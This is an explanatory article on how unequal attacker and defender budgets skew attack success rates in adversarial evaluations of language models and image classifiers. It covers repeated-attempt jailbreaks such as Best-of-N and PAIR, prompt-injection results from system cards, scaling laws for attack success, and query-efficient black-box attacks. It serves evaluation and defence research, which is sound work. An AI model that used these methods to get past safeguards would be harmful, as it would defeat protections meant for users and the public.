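# How unequal attacker and defender budgets skew adversarial evaluations of AI models

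## What a robustness score measures and where budgets enter it

An adversarial evaluation is a test in which someone tries to make an AI system misbehave and counts how often this works. Companies, government institutes and university groups run such tests on language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, mainly to find out whether a model that refuses a dangerous request will keep refusing under pressure. They usually report the attack success rate (ASR), which is the percentage of attack goals in a test set that the attacker achieves. A low ASR is taken as a sign of robustness, but it also depends on each side's budget, meaning the resources it could use, such as the number of tries the attacker had and the checks the defender ran on every answer. These budgets often differ between tests of the same model.

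### From a harmful request to a percentage

Every such test has an attacker, a target, a defence and a judge. The target is the model under attack. The attacker may be a person, a program or a second AI model. The defence is everything meant to stop the attacker from getting a harmful answer, including the target's training to refuse and any filters around it. The judge, which may also be a person, a program or a model, decides whether an attempt succeeded.

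The attack is often a jailbreak, in which a user's input gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads for the user, and the model follows them against the user's wishes.

In a small example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran PAIR, an automated jailbreak from 2023, against Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights. They began with 50 harmful requests from a public list. For each request, an attacker model wrote a reworded version, the target answered it, and a judge model scored the answer. After a failure, the attacker model revised its wording and tried again. The search ran along three lines of up to three rounds each, so the target gave at most nine answers per request. A final scoring covered the last version from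 each line, and the request counted as broken if the best score passed a threshold. Ten of the 50 requests were broken, for an ASR of 20%.

The same attack on the same model scored 90% with another judge, a simple program that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Many useless answers pass such a check. For example, when the researchers translated requests into languages with few speakers, one target model often just translated them back into English.

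The name "attack success rate" is itself a little misleading, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, because the figure counts goals and not attacks. Written out for a limit of k attempts, where an attempt is one adversarial input that the target answers and the judge assesses:

ASR@k = (goals with at least one success within k attempts) ÷ (all goals in the test set)

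The 20% above could rest on up to 450 answers from the target, and one bad answer out of nine could be enough for a goal to count as broken. Larger evaluations have the same structure. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, against four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful goals.

A robustness score also depends on what the attacker can see. PAIR is a black-box attack, meaning it needs only the target's inputs and outputs. A white-box attack also uses the model's weights and gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. Outsiders normally have that access only to open-weight models, which developers publish for download. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found these models especially hard to protect. According to its *Frontier AI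 Trends Report* of December 2025, anyone who holds the weights can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off the monitoring models around them.

The "model" in a league table may or may not include its filters. This December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that tests closed models through their developers' own services, and open-weight models on local machines without safety classifiers. This fairly represents what a motivated attacker would face in each case, but it also means that the defence differs from row to row.

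### Where the budgets sit

Most of the budgets in an evaluation belong to the attacker, though the defender has some as well:

- Attempts per goal, the k above. Published tests range from a single attempt to hundreds.
- Tokens per attempt. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. A longer input has room for more persuasion, and Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that the length of the target's answer also affects the ASR.
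- Attacker calls, the responses from models that help write the attacks. By Beyer and colleagues' count, PAIR in its standard form takes up to 60 for each harmful request, along with 60 answers from the target and 60 verdicts from the judge.
- Gradient steps, in white-box attacks. The best-known of these, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), takes 500 steps by default and needs about 256,000 forward passes, or runs of the network, per request. It then submits one finished prompt.
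- Human hours, where people write or steer the attacks.
- The target's reasoning length. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and whoever configures the model decides how much of it to pay for.
- Extra filters: separate programs or models that screen the request, the reasoning or the answer.

GCG needs about as few attempts as any attack could, but it is among the attacks that use the most computation, so the choice of unit from this list can decide which attack looks efficient.

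A defense can also make a model less useful by causing it to refuse harmless requests, and measures of computation do not capture that loss. A model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero, but nobody would use it. Artificial Analysis therefore combines the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests with the rate at which it answers harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals.

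### One model at 2% and at 87%

Suppose that each attempt on each goal succeeds with probability 2%, independently of the others. The attacker fails k times in a row with probability 0.98^k, and so succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^k. For the same model, this probability is 2% at k = 1, 18% at k = 10 and 87% at k = 100. For a general success probability p, the formula is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

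Now take a second model with p = 0.1%, which makes it one-twentieth as likely to break on any one attempt. If its testers allow 100 attempts, they will report an attack success rate of 9.5%. Neither this score nor the first model's 2% at one attempt can be interpreted without k, and a reader who compares them without it will pick the weaker model as the safer one.

In real attacks, some goals are harder than others, and an attacker who learns from refusals is not making independent draws, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of success. Nguyen and colleagues put their 50 requests, undisguised, to Llama 2-7B, a model from 2023. When they made each request once, their stricter judge counted none of the answers as harmful, but when they made each request 100 times, it counted at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests. One of the researchers read the answers and, by an informal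 standard, put the share nearer 42%.

The gap between the stricter judge and the human reader matters more as attempts increase, because each attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successful attacks, and its errors are independent, then after 100 attempts per goal it will have marked about 63% of goals as broken even if the target never gave a harmful answer. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking apparent successes by hand, especially for attacks that use many attempts.

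Some published comparisons have the simpler problem of unequal k. In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported an 89% ASR for a new attack on Llama 2 13B, against 31% for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the new attack drew 392 responses per request and kept the most promising, whereas GCG drew one. If each response to a request had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 responses would succeed 98% of the time. The new attack may well have been better, but comparing 89% with 31% cannot establish that.

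The ranking of attacks can even reverse when budgets change. On Vicuna-7B, another older model, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that repeatedly rewrites the prompt had a 64% success rate with up to 25 target responses per goal, while one that wraps the request in a science-fiction story had a 32% success rate with one response. When each attack could use at most five responses, rewriting fell to 16% and the story rose to 66%. The change also cut rewriting from five starting points to one, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the number of responses alone.

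Some publishers now print the budget with the score. The red-teaming company Gray Swan labels the safeguard results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* "Chance of a break within one attempt". For chemical-weapons requests, the November 2026 entries are 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. The label makes the two figures comparable, but they aren't enough to determine the chance of a break within a hundred attempts. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that chance would be 76% if the formula above held, and far lower if the weakness is limited to a few goals.

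### How much effort a break takes

Computer security has long used the term "work factor" for the effort needed to break a system. A password of four lower-case letters has 26^4 = 456,976 possibilities. That is a serious obstacle to someone typing guesses by hand, but a machine that tries a million per second can test them all in under half a second. The password is breakable in both cases, so calling it "breakable" doesn't distinguish them. For cryptography, the US standards agency NIST formally defines *security strength* as a number tied to the amount of work, counted in operations, needed to break an algorithm or system.

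A yes-or-no verdict is about as uninformative for language models as it is for the password. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested, so a yes-or-no verdict would show no improvement. But between two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to break the safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. A publicly known trick worked on the earlier model, while the later one required a new attack.

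Other evaluators express the work factor in money. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of July 2026 with random combinations of known jailbreak techniques for *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the safety research group FAR.AI. They put the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a lower bound on the cost, which FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates at $14,000.

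These figures are less certain than a count of passwords because nobody can list all the ways into a language model. A measured work factor is what one kind of attacker needed using one method. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and a lower bound from random search does not hold for an attacker who searches more cleverly. Skill made a large difference in their own tests on Grok 4.5, where 63 of 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of 500 that experts had put together.

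Effort is also only one factor in how serious a break is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has proposed grading jailbreaks much as security teams grade software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the grade would depend on how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak applies and how easy it is to deploy.

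### Why evaluators cap budgets

Evaluators cannot let an attacker run until it has tried every possible attack on a language model, because any text is a legitimate input. Whether an answer is harmful is also partly a matter of opinion. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with research on image classifiers, which by convention let the attacker change each pixel by at most a small fixed amount and counted a wrong label as success. Companies also update their hosted models without notice, so a second team may not be testing the same system as the first. Timm and colleagues deliberately limited their toolkit to 67 published or adapted techniques, but these still allowed more than 100 million combinations, of which they ran 1,500.

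Running GCG on 150 goals at the default settings that Beyer and colleagues describe takes about 38 million forward passes for a single target model. To reduce computation, researchers have used fewer goals, with some test sets as small as 40 or 50, but this makes the measured success rate less precise. Even with 150 goals, 75 successes give a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 58%. A team with a fixed amount of computation therefore has to choose between more goals, which narrow that interval, and more attempts per goal, which come closer to what a persistent attacker would do. Beyer and colleagues concede that small tests are useful, since they let academic groups try out ideas quickly and can reveal an effect if it is large enough.

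Every evaluation stops the attack at some point, and teams choose different stopping points. Using the same test set and judge does not remove this difference. *Fair ASR* (2026) observes that many evaluations keep each attack's original search settings, which leaves differences in budget uncontrolled. Budgets can differ even more between attacker and defender. A developer may have worked on safety training for months and run filters on every answer, while the test attacker gets nine tries. In another evaluation, a team of experts may work for days on an open-weight model with no added safeguards. When budgets are this unequal, it is unclear how much of the score reflects the model and how much reflects the difference in budgets.

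## How attack success grows with the number of attempts

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

An attacker with no particular skill can still use a large budget by randomly changing a request and sending it again. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tests this method. The paper's program randomly changes the capitalization of a harmful request, shuffles some of its letters, and sends the result to the target. It repeats this with fresh changes until it gets a harmful answer or the budget runs out. N is the number of altered copies, which is the k in ASR@k. The attack is black-box, and no attempt uses the results of earlier ones.

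With 10,000 copies per goal, the attack succeeded on 89% of goals against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models in 2024. It also worked on models that take images, by varying the background and font of written text, and on models that take speech, by varying pitch, speed and background noise. Circuit breakers, then among the best open-source defences, did not stop it.

Developers have since made a lot of progress against crude disguises. None of these results repeats *Best-of-N* exactly on newer models, but *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tried six fixed disguises, including encodings and ciphers, on each of its 7,826 goals. In 46,956 attempts per model, its judges confirmed 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5, so the attacks succeeded on at most about 1% of goals for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. Six attempts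 per goal is far fewer than the 10,000 in *Best-of-N*, so we can't infer from these low rates how often a patient attacker would succeed.

The lasting result from 2024 is the shape of the curve. Success kept rising over several orders of magnitude of k, and roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR@k) ≈ a · k^(−b)

The left-hand side falls to zero as the ASR approaches 100%, and every tenfold increase in k divides it by the same factor, 10^b. This gives a straight line on logarithmic axes, which an evaluator can measure at small k and extend to large k. A better attack can reach the same ASR in fewer attempts. When Hughes and colleagues combined random changes with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of compliance, they needed only 1/28 as many attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as with random changes alone.

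However, the power law was an empirical fit, and it did not explain why the slope b varied so much between attacks, targets and judges.

### Why growth slows down

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives every goal the same chance of breaking, climbs to nearly 100% much faster than the measured curves do. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain the difference with a method called SABER, which lets goals differ in difficulty.

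1. Each goal has its own chance θ of breaking on any one attempt. It survives k independent attempts with probability (1 − θ)^k.
2. The share of the test set still unbroken after k attempts is the average of (1 − θ)^k over all goals.
3. The values of θ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to θ^(α−1) · (1 − θ)^(β−1), so α controls the shape near 0 and β the shape near 1. The average of θ, which equals ASR@1, is α/(α + β).
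4. For this distribution the average in step 2 has an exact form, Γ(α+β)Γ(β+k) / [Γ(β)Γ(α+β+k)]. Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.
5. For large k, the ratio Γ(β+k)/Γ(α+β+k) is close to k^(−α).

The result is:

ASR@k ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · k^(−α)

For the parameter values that Feng and colleagues usually found, the approximation in step 5 is off by less than about one percentage point when k is at least 20. They give a correction for smaller k.

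A goal that has survived j attempts is probably harder than average, and under the Beta distribution the chance that the next attempt breaks it is α/(α + β + j). With α = 0.6 and β = 5.4, the first attempt succeeds 10% of the time, but the chance on the next attempt falls to 3.8% after ten failures and 0.6% after a hundred. It falls because the easy goals have already been broken and only the hard ones remain, not because the target has become more robust.

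The exponent α determines how quickly attack success grows with more attempts. After k attempts, most of the unbroken goals have a θ below roughly 1/k. Near zero, the share of goals with θ below a small value x is proportional to x^α, so the unbroken share falls roughly as k^(−α). A small α means that many goals are nearly safe, so growth is slow. Ten times as many attempts leave 63% of the unbroken goals unbroken when α = 0.2, and 25% when α = 0.6.

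Feng and colleagues' formula implies that risk grows more slowly when α is small, though one passage in their paper mistakenly says it grows rapidly. Starting from an ASR of 50% at 100 attempts, an attacker needs about 1,800 attempts to reach 95% if α is 0.8, and about 32,000 if α is 0.4.

### Why the curves of two attacks can cross

The success rate at one attempt depends on α/(α + β), while growth at large k depends on α. One attack can therefore have a higher success rate than another at one attempt but a lower rate at large k. The parameters in this table are invented. For comparison, every goal in the last column has the same 10% chance.

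| Attempts per goal | α = 0.2, β = 0.6 | α = 0.6, β = 5.4 | Same 10% chance for every goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 51% | 47% | 65% |
| 100 | 69% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 96% | over 99.9% |

The attack with α = 0.2 succeeds very easily on some goals and almost never succeeds on others. The attack with α = 0.6 is weaker on average but has some chance of success on most goals, and its overall success rate overtakes the first attack's soon after ten attempts.

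Feng and colleagues observed such a crossing on GPT-4.1-mini. They compared the random letter changes of Best-of-N with ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write adversarial endings for harmful requests. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate at one attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. They led by 83% to 67% at 200 attempts and by 93% to 75% at 1,000. In Nguyen and colleagues' reversal on Vicuna-7B, the number of starting points also changed, which made the cause unclear. Feng and colleagues kept both attacks the same at every k, so their reversal came from the number of attempts alone.

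If a new safeguard halves θ for every goal, the attacker needs about twice as many attempts to get the same result, and α doesn't change. An attacker who has automated the attack and pays little per query can easily double k. To flatten the curve, a safeguard has to push more goals close to θ = 0. It isn't clear how often safeguards manage this. In the discussion below the Best-of-N announcement, a reader relayed a conference claim that defences against many-shot jailbreaking only shift the curve downwards, and asked whether any defence changes the exponent.

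### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

A law of this kind is useful because an evaluator can run a cheap test and estimate the result of an expensive one. Feng and colleagues run n attempts on every goal, count the successes for each, and find the α and β that make those counts most likely. Their best-performing estimate then starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only α to extend it:

ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/k)^α

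If 100 attempts per goal break half of the goals and α = 0.4, going to 1,000 attempts multiplies the unbroken share by (100/1,000)^0.4, or about 0.4, so ASR@1000 is about 80%. If all goals had the same success probability per attempt, each further 100 attempts would break half of the remaining goals, and ASR@1000 would be 99.9%. The older power-law formula, set to match the same 50% at 100 attempts and with an exponent of 0.4, gives 76%. It agrees with the first calculation only when the ASR is already close to 100%.

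To test the method, Feng and colleagues used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. They ran three attacks against GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored the answers with two judges, for twelve combinations in all. They predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request, then ran 1,000 attempts to check the predictions.

The predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract and the results table, but by 1.25 according to the introduction. The lower figure is close to the 1.3 that Feng and colleagues report for a test with 200 attempts per goal. The largest error was about six points, for random letter changes on GPT-4.1-mini with the stricter judge, where the predicted success rate was 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%.

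A simpler method did much worse, with an average error of 12.04 points. It takes each goal's success rate θ over the first 100 attempts and estimates the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts as 1 − (1 − θ)^1000. This treats every goal without a success so far as unbreakable, so the method never overestimated. Most of SABER's advantage comes from allowing for goals that have not broken yet but will.

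The method also worked well with smaller samples. The average error rose from 1.7 points with 159 goals to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. Predicting how many attempts an attacker needs is harder. For one attack on the Llama model, Feng and colleagues estimated that reaching an ASR of 95% would take 382 attempts, but it took 320.

These are good results for extrapolating to ten or twenty times the measured budget. Beyond that, small errors in α matter more. In the worked example, an α of 0.3 or 0.5 would change the prediction for 1,000 attempts to 75% or 84%, respectively. The fitted values also apply only to one combination of attack, target, judge and set of goals, so an evaluator who changes any of these has to measure again.

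### When growth becomes exponential

The Beta distribution always includes some goals with θ arbitrarily close to zero. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, asked what happens when an attack is strong enough to remove them. Their theorem covers a more general family of distributions and gives the unbroken share for large k as:

1 − ASR@k ≈ C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

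The exponent ν corresponds to SABER's α. The new exponential term depends on the hardest goals. If some goals are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and the unbroken share falls polynomially, as in SABER. If even the hardest goal has some minimum chance of breaking on each attempt, μ is positive and the exponential term eventually dominates.

In the earlier example, half of the goals were unbroken at 100 attempts and the exponent was 0.4. Polynomial growth would leave about 20% of goals unbroken after 1,000 attempts. If each attempt instead had at least a 1% chance of success on every goal, fewer than one goal in 10,000 would remain unbroken after the same number of attempts.

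Halder and colleagues looked for both polynomial and exponential growth in Llama and OLMo models, with another small model, Mistral-7B, as the judge. They sampled many answers to harmful requests, first as written and then with text added by two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN. They call the added text a prompt injection, although here it is part of the user's own request. Without the added text, growth was polynomial. With it, growth shifted towards exponential on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, but stayed close to polynomial on a stronger model, which they list as GPT-Turbo-4.5.

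They attribute the outcome to the strength of the attack relative to the target's safety training, and illustrate this with a simplified model borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets. In the model, possible answers form clusters, some of which count as unsafe, and an attack acts as a pull towards the unsafe ones. A strong pull gives every request some chance of an unsafe answer, but under a weak pull some requests still lead almost always to safe answers, and these slow the attacker down.

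This toy model has two-valued tokens and is very different from a real language model, so the measured curves are better evidence. They suggest that small open-weight models, which many academic tests use because they are cheap to run, may poorly predict how fast attack success grows on stronger models.

### What developers' system cards report

Anthropic's late-2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the company's tests of the model, includes a prompt-injection test at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Gray Swan built the test from attacks that expert red-teamers had submitted to its competitions, choosing those that worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the attack success rates as 4.7% for 1 attempt, 33.6% for 10 and 63% for 100.

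If each attempt had a constant 4.7% chance of success, the success rate would be 38% at ten attempts and 99% at a hundred. The actual rate is close to that at ten attempts, but then grows much more slowly. A single Beta curve does not fit all three figures well either, since one that passes through the rates at 1 and 10 attempts would reach about 85% at 100. Perhaps a group of scenarios is much harder than the rest. The attempts also come from a fixed collection of attacks, some of them probably similar, and this lack of independence may contribute to the slowdown.

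The Opus 4.5 card also includes results for Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that adapts to its target. In coding tasks with extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before acting, Shade's success rate rose from 0.3% with one attempt to 10% with 200. VentureBeat reported figures for the next model, Opus 4.6, from its February 2026 card. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, the success rate was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. With safeguards, the rate for 200 attempts was 57.1%.

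Anthropic's card for Opus 5 shows how much attack success can vary between scenarios. In computer-use tasks with thinking, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800, and all the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios. The attacker succeeded on roughly one attempt in 13 in that scenario and failed all 200 attempts in each of the others.

The table compares these results with the success rates we would expect if every attempt had the same chance of succeeding. None of these configurations had additional safeguards against prompt injection, except possibly GPT-5.6 Sol, which Gray Swan tested through its public service.

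| Model and test | Success at one attempt, or per attempt | Attempts | Scenarios broken | With a constant chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, competition attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 200 | 10% | 45% |
| Opus 4.5, computer use, standard thinking | 0.71% | 200 | 29% | 76% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, extended thinking | 17.8% | 200 | 79% | nearly 100% |
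| Opus 5, computer use, with thinking | 0.54% | 200 | 7% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer competition attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 20% | 38% |

The real rate is below the constant-chance figure in every row, as expected from Feng and colleagues' account, but these tests are too small to determine the exact form of the curve.

The measured benefit of a safeguard can also depend on the number of attempts. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, Anthropic's computer-use safeguards cut the success rate of a single attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%. At 200 attempts, the success rate was 85.7% without the safeguards and 92.9% with them. The test had 14 scenarios, so that increase is a single scenario and probably noise, but the safeguards clearly did little to hinder a persistent attacker.

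### Why figures from different cards don't line up

For Opus 5, Anthropic replaced the older competition benchmark, on which it said its models had been scoring near the maximum for several releases. The new benchmark had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and Anthropic reported results at up to 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. The rate for Opus 5 was lower than the success rate of a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol.

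This test allows a useful comparison between models because they all faced the same attacks at the same k. Anthropic flagged Gemini 3.1 Pro as an exception because competitors had developed some of the attacks against it. The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 63% for Opus 4.5, however, come from different sets of attacks, with 15 attempts for Opus 5 and 100 for Opus 4.5. Opus 5 is probably more robust, but the ratio of the two figures doesn't measure by how much.

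Attack success rates at the same k may still not be comparable, because the benchmark and safeguards can differ. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 uses an updated benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, on which the rate for Opus 5 is 4.8% after 15 attempts. Anthropic had also switched on classifiers that hand some blocked requests to an older model. The rate for Fable 5.1 was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

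The coding results changed even more. In the Opus 5 card, Shade succeeded on 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 with thinking. In the Fable 5.1 card, the same attacker succeeded on 2.68%. By then, because of new classifiers, the older Opus 4.8 was answering 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded on 90.93% of attempts. All three success rates come from 200 attempts per scenario. Because Gray Swan had optimized the stronger attacker on the test scenarios, Anthropic treats it as a stress test and doesn't use its success rates to forecast real attacks.

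The cards also mix two ways of counting. The 0.56% is the share of all attempts that succeeded. ASR@200, the share of scenarios with at least one success, was 13 out of 40, or 32.5%, in the same run. Someone who sees only the smaller number could easily conclude that a persistent attacker has less than a 1% chance of getting in.

Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the new system card, which again covers prompt injection, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

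### Reading diminishing returns

In outside tests, too, most successes came early. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface* tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and its revised version added Fable 5.1. Its strongest attack was a tree search, in which an attacker model writes several versions of a request and develops the promising ones, for up to three rounds. The first round produced 247 of the 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of the 670 against Fable 5.1. The paper concludes that more rounds bring an attacker diminishing returns.

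Each additional round adds less than the one before, but the total can still grow substantially. In the invented example with α = 0.6 and β = 5.4, the first attempt breaks 10% of all goals, the second another 7.7% and the third another 6.2%, yet the attack has broken 84% by the hundredth attempt. Three rounds are too few to distinguish a curve like this from one that levels off at about 45%.

How much tree search adds over a single attempt also depends on the target model. Against Fable 5, tree search succeeded on 5.0% of goals, while rewording each request once with a persuasive framing succeeded on 0.4%. Against Fable 5.1, the figures were 8.8% and 7.6%. A test that allowed only one attempt would therefore have shown a much larger difference between the two models than the tree search did. Part of the difference between the models may come from the attacker, since the study used a newer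 attacker model against Fable 5.1.

Part of the remaining gap exists because Fable 5 refused to answer more often. It answered 56% of the adversarial requests in these two attacks, while Opus 4.8 answered 91%. Among the answered requests, tree search succeeded at almost the same rate on both models, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8.

### The limits of extrapolation

SABER assumes that attempts are independent and that θ, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, stays fixed for each goal. These assumptions suit random letter changes but not an attacker model that reads each refusal and revises its next request, because a useful discovery raises the chance of success on every later attempt. A curve fitted to the first 100 attempts would then underestimate later success. It can also overestimate success if the attacker keeps revising one bad idea, because the attempts fail together and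 a hundred of them may be no more likely to succeed than a few independent ones.

Some goals may be impossible to achieve with any number of attempts. A model that lacks the information needed for a task cannot explain it correctly, however often the attacker asks. The law does not account for such goals, since the ASR it predicts always approaches 100% as k grows. If 30% of the goals in the earlier worked example were impossible, the ASR could never exceed 70%, but the law would still predict 80% at 1,000 attempts.

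Small tests cannot show which attack goals are impossible. If an attacker has a 1% chance of achieving a goal on each attempt, there is a 13% chance that 200 attempts will all fail, so some scenarios that look unbreakable in a system card could fall to an attacker with a few hundred more tries. On a log-scale plot, a true ceiling and very slow growth can look the same until the number of attempts is far beyond what most evaluators can pay for.

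False alarms by the judge accumulate as the number of attempts, k, grows, and inflate the measured success rate. Under Halder and colleagues' theorem, they give every goal a minimum chance of counting as "broken" on each attempt, so a success curve that should be polynomial or flat becomes exponential. SABER's fit cannot correct for this, because it treats the attacker, target and judge as one system and predicts the successes the judge will count.

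Even careful judges disagree widely about which attacks succeeded. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface* sent 6,840 apparent successes to five judge models from different companies. The strictest, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed 20% of them, and the most lenient, GPT-6 Astra Pro, confirmed 66.5%. The voting rule also changes which model looks weaker. If one judge's vote is enough to count an attack as successful, Opus 4.8 has a slightly higher attack success rate than Fable 5.1, at 10.4% against 9.9%. If all five must agree, Fable 5.1's rate is about three times that of Opus 4.8, at 4.1% against 1.4%.

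## Query limits in attacks on image classifiers

Researchers who attack image classifiers began routinely reporting the attacker's budget several years before jailbreak tests became common. The attacker takes a photo that the classifier labels correctly, say as a cat, and changes the pixel values slightly until the label changes. The altered image must stay within an agreed distance of the original, so that a person would still see the cat. The budget is usually counted in queries. A query is one image sent to the classifier and one answer back, and it corresponds to a target call on a language model.

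### Estimating a gradient from outside

A white-box attacker can compute the gradient in a single backward pass through the network. A black-box attacker has to estimate it by changing the image and comparing the scores that come back. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used the textbook method for measuring a slope:

∂f/∂x_i ≈ [f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)] ÷ 2h

Here x is the image, f is a loss calculated from the classifier's scores, e_i changes only the i-th pixel value, and h is a tiny step. Each pixel value therefore takes two queries. Inception-v3, a classifier attacked in several of these papers, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 values in total. One complete gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack can need hundreds of gradients.

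ZOO made this practical by updating only 128 values at a time and by searching for a coarse 32-by-32 pattern, which it then enlarged to cover the photo. Within 1,500 rounds, or about 384,000 queries, it changed Inception-v3's label on 88.9% of 150 photos. The white-box attack it was modelled on succeeded on 100%. The researchers stated their limit in rounds and reported that the 1,500 rounds took about 20 minutes per photo.

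A year later, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, made the number of queries itself the constraint. They also stopped measuring pixels one by one. Their attack changes all the pixel values at once in a random direction u, measures the loss on both sides, and averages the slopes over m such directions:

gradient ≈ (1/m) · Σ [f(x + σ·u_j) − f(x − σ·u_j)] ÷ 2σ · u_j

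The step size σ plays the role of h. This estimate takes 2m queries however many pixels the image has, and Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per estimate. With so few directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions, a single estimate is mostly noise, but it points in the right direction on average, which is enough for an attacker who takes many small steps. Their median attack on Inception-v3 needed 11,550 queries, about 2% of what a single pixel-by-pixel gradient would have needed.

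### Scores or only labels

The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on how much of the model's output it can see. Ilyas and colleagues tested attacks with three levels of access, each aiming to force a randomly chosen wrong label. With the scores for all labels, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images. With only the top label and its score, it succeeded on 93.6%, and the median number of queries rose to 49,624. With only the top label, it succeeded on 90%, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

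An attacker who sees only the label can get a rough substitute for a score by adding random noise to an image many times and checking how often the label stays the same. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 noisy copies for each substitute score, which explains most of the 54-fold increase in the median number of queries.

These differences matter because queries take time and money. One commercial image filter cost about $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would cost about $22 with full scores and $6,500 with labels only.

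Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, had already found a different way to attack with labels alone. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original photo in small random steps. It keeps a step only if the label stays wrong. The resulting changes were about as small as those from the best white-box attacks. However, according to Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, the attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably.

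*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduced HopSkipJump, which also uses the failed steps that the Boundary Attack discards. It first finds a point on the boundary between the right label and a wrong one. From there it tries many random directions, multiplies each by +1 if the resulting label is wrong and −1 if it is right, and averages the results. The average again estimates the gradient's direction, but from one-bit answers instead of scores.

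Attackers who can see a model's scores can succeed without its gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that recolours a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if it makes the correct label less likely. On Inception-v3, the attack failed on 0.3% of images and used a median of 24 queries.

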